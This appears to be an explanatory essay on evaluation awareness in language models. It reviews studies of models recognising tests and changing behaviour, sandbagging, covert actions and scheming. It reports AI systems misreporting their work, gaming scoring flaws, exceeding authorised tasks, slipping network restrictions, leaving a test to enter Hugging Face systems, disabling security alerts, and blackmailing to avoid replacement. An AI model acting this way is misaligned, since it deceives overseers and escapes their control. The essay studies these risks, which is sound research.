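Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures both how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

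A model that recognises a test may behave the same, better or worse. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to avoid covert actions, which fell from about 13% to 0.4%. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers also found that recognising a test made covert actions rarer, so part of the improvement may have come from models behaving well because they knew they were being tested, as in the worked example.

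Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six OpenAI models they studied handled warnings worse in a safety test than in comparable real use. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

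The result seems to depend on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings. They succeeded only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in the task, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised their scores substantially and telling them the wrong one lowered them substantially.

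These models were trying to give the expected answer but often guessed wrong, so a failure was poor evidence of a bad objective. The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately and used a small sample of six models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

A small outside experiment on a newer model points the other way again. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one environment, which peralice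 chose because the added line seemed likely to be revealing. That line also hints at what the test measures, so it may have worked the same way naming the purpose did for Hsu and Arnesen.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a review of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell which row of the worked example applies, if any.

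### Behaviour and motive

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on how it reported its work.

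OpenAI's tests found that behaviour, but none of the reported results shows a concealed aim. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also become less likely to leave hard tasks unfinished, and that Jain described a difficult balance between persistence and staying within limits. A model trained to push through obstacles might overstep its limits and misreport without any further goal. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* makes clear that a different model slipped past network restrictions during training on 20 September.

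Infobae describes another OpenAI case, in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. Guessing its motive from the action alone could be misleading, because switching off security alerts looks like an attempt to escape oversight.

The evidence on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, concerns whether a model can do it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model released before the withheld one, says that Astra could underperform in tests without being detected. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

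Transformer quotes an OpenAI researcher, Marcus Williams, who is "very worried" that Astra underperforms on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. This suspicion about the model's motive is hard to confirm or dismiss because OpenAI also says it would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging. If so, tests are nearly as likely to find no sandbagging whether or not the model sandbags, and by Bayes' rule, that result should barely change the probability that it does. Redwood Research argues more generally that passing an alignment assessment is weak evidence if a model can recognise audits and conceal its aims.

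The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising them as tests, according to the OpenAI document quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its scores are weaker evidence of alignment than its predecessor's if recognising a test improves behaviour, and stronger evidence if it worsens behaviour, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

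### Whether there is an objective to hide

Some researchers doubt that the informed player, an AI system that knows its objective and hides it, exists. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues argued in 2025 that research on scheming risks repeating the mistakes of early attempts to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. One of their concerns is that a test scenario may lead a model to play a role. Kovařík and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when the scenario indicated that another model was about to replace it. The testers had supplied both the threat of replacement and the compromising secret, and a story with those elements strongly suggests blackmail as the next step.

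The objection is a good reason not to infer a lasting desire for survival from such a scene, but a weaker reason to ignore the behaviour, because a model playing a part can do real damage if it has access to real tools. Digital Trends describes how OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity test while trying to complete their assignment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

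Researchers can also look for the behaviour in tasks that don't include a story suggesting it. peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with accidental flaws in its scoring, and the model exploited them. This is some evidence that role-play doesn't fully explain the behaviour, but it shows only that the model pursued a score, which is not a hidden objective.

A second objection is that a system may have no stable objective. The models in this section fix the type before play begins, whereas a language model's behaviour can shift with the wording of a request. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study of ten mostly older models that received rules conflicting with 32 values, such as sympathy. Models followed the rules more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by 5 to 50 percentage points on average. About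 a quarter of the variation in these gaps depended on the pairing of model and value. One hidden objective per model would not obviously produce that pattern, although the rules' wording also varied from value to value.

If the objection is right, testing becomes a matter of sampling. The developer estimates how often the system misbehaves across the situations it will meet, rather than trying to determine which of two types it is. Twenty clean tests are weak evidence that this rate is low, since a system that misbehaves 14% of the time would still pass all twenty about one time in twenty. But more tests would always help, provided they resembled real use.

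Rauba and colleagues answer doubts about the rationality assumption by arguing that developers explicitly train language models to optimise objectives, so treating them as maximisers is often more reasonable than treating people that way. This isn't enough to justify the assumption, because a training process that maximises a score needn't produce a system that pursues that score, or any single objective.

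A better reply, from Kovařík and colleagues, is that a system only needs to behave as if it were strategic. Volkswagen's diesel cars had no goals, but they detected emissions tests and ran cleanly during them. In another of their examples, researchers tried to prevent fast replication in simulated organisms by checking their replication rates in particular episodes. Without any planning, the organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

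This reply justifies checking for such a gap whatever one believes about machine goals, but it doesn't justify every prediction of the strategic models. The engineers could rig the cars only for the kind of test they had anticipated, and a habit selected by training may likewise fail on an unfamiliar test. A system that is actually pursuing a hidden objective, however, could work out what a new test was for and adjust to it.
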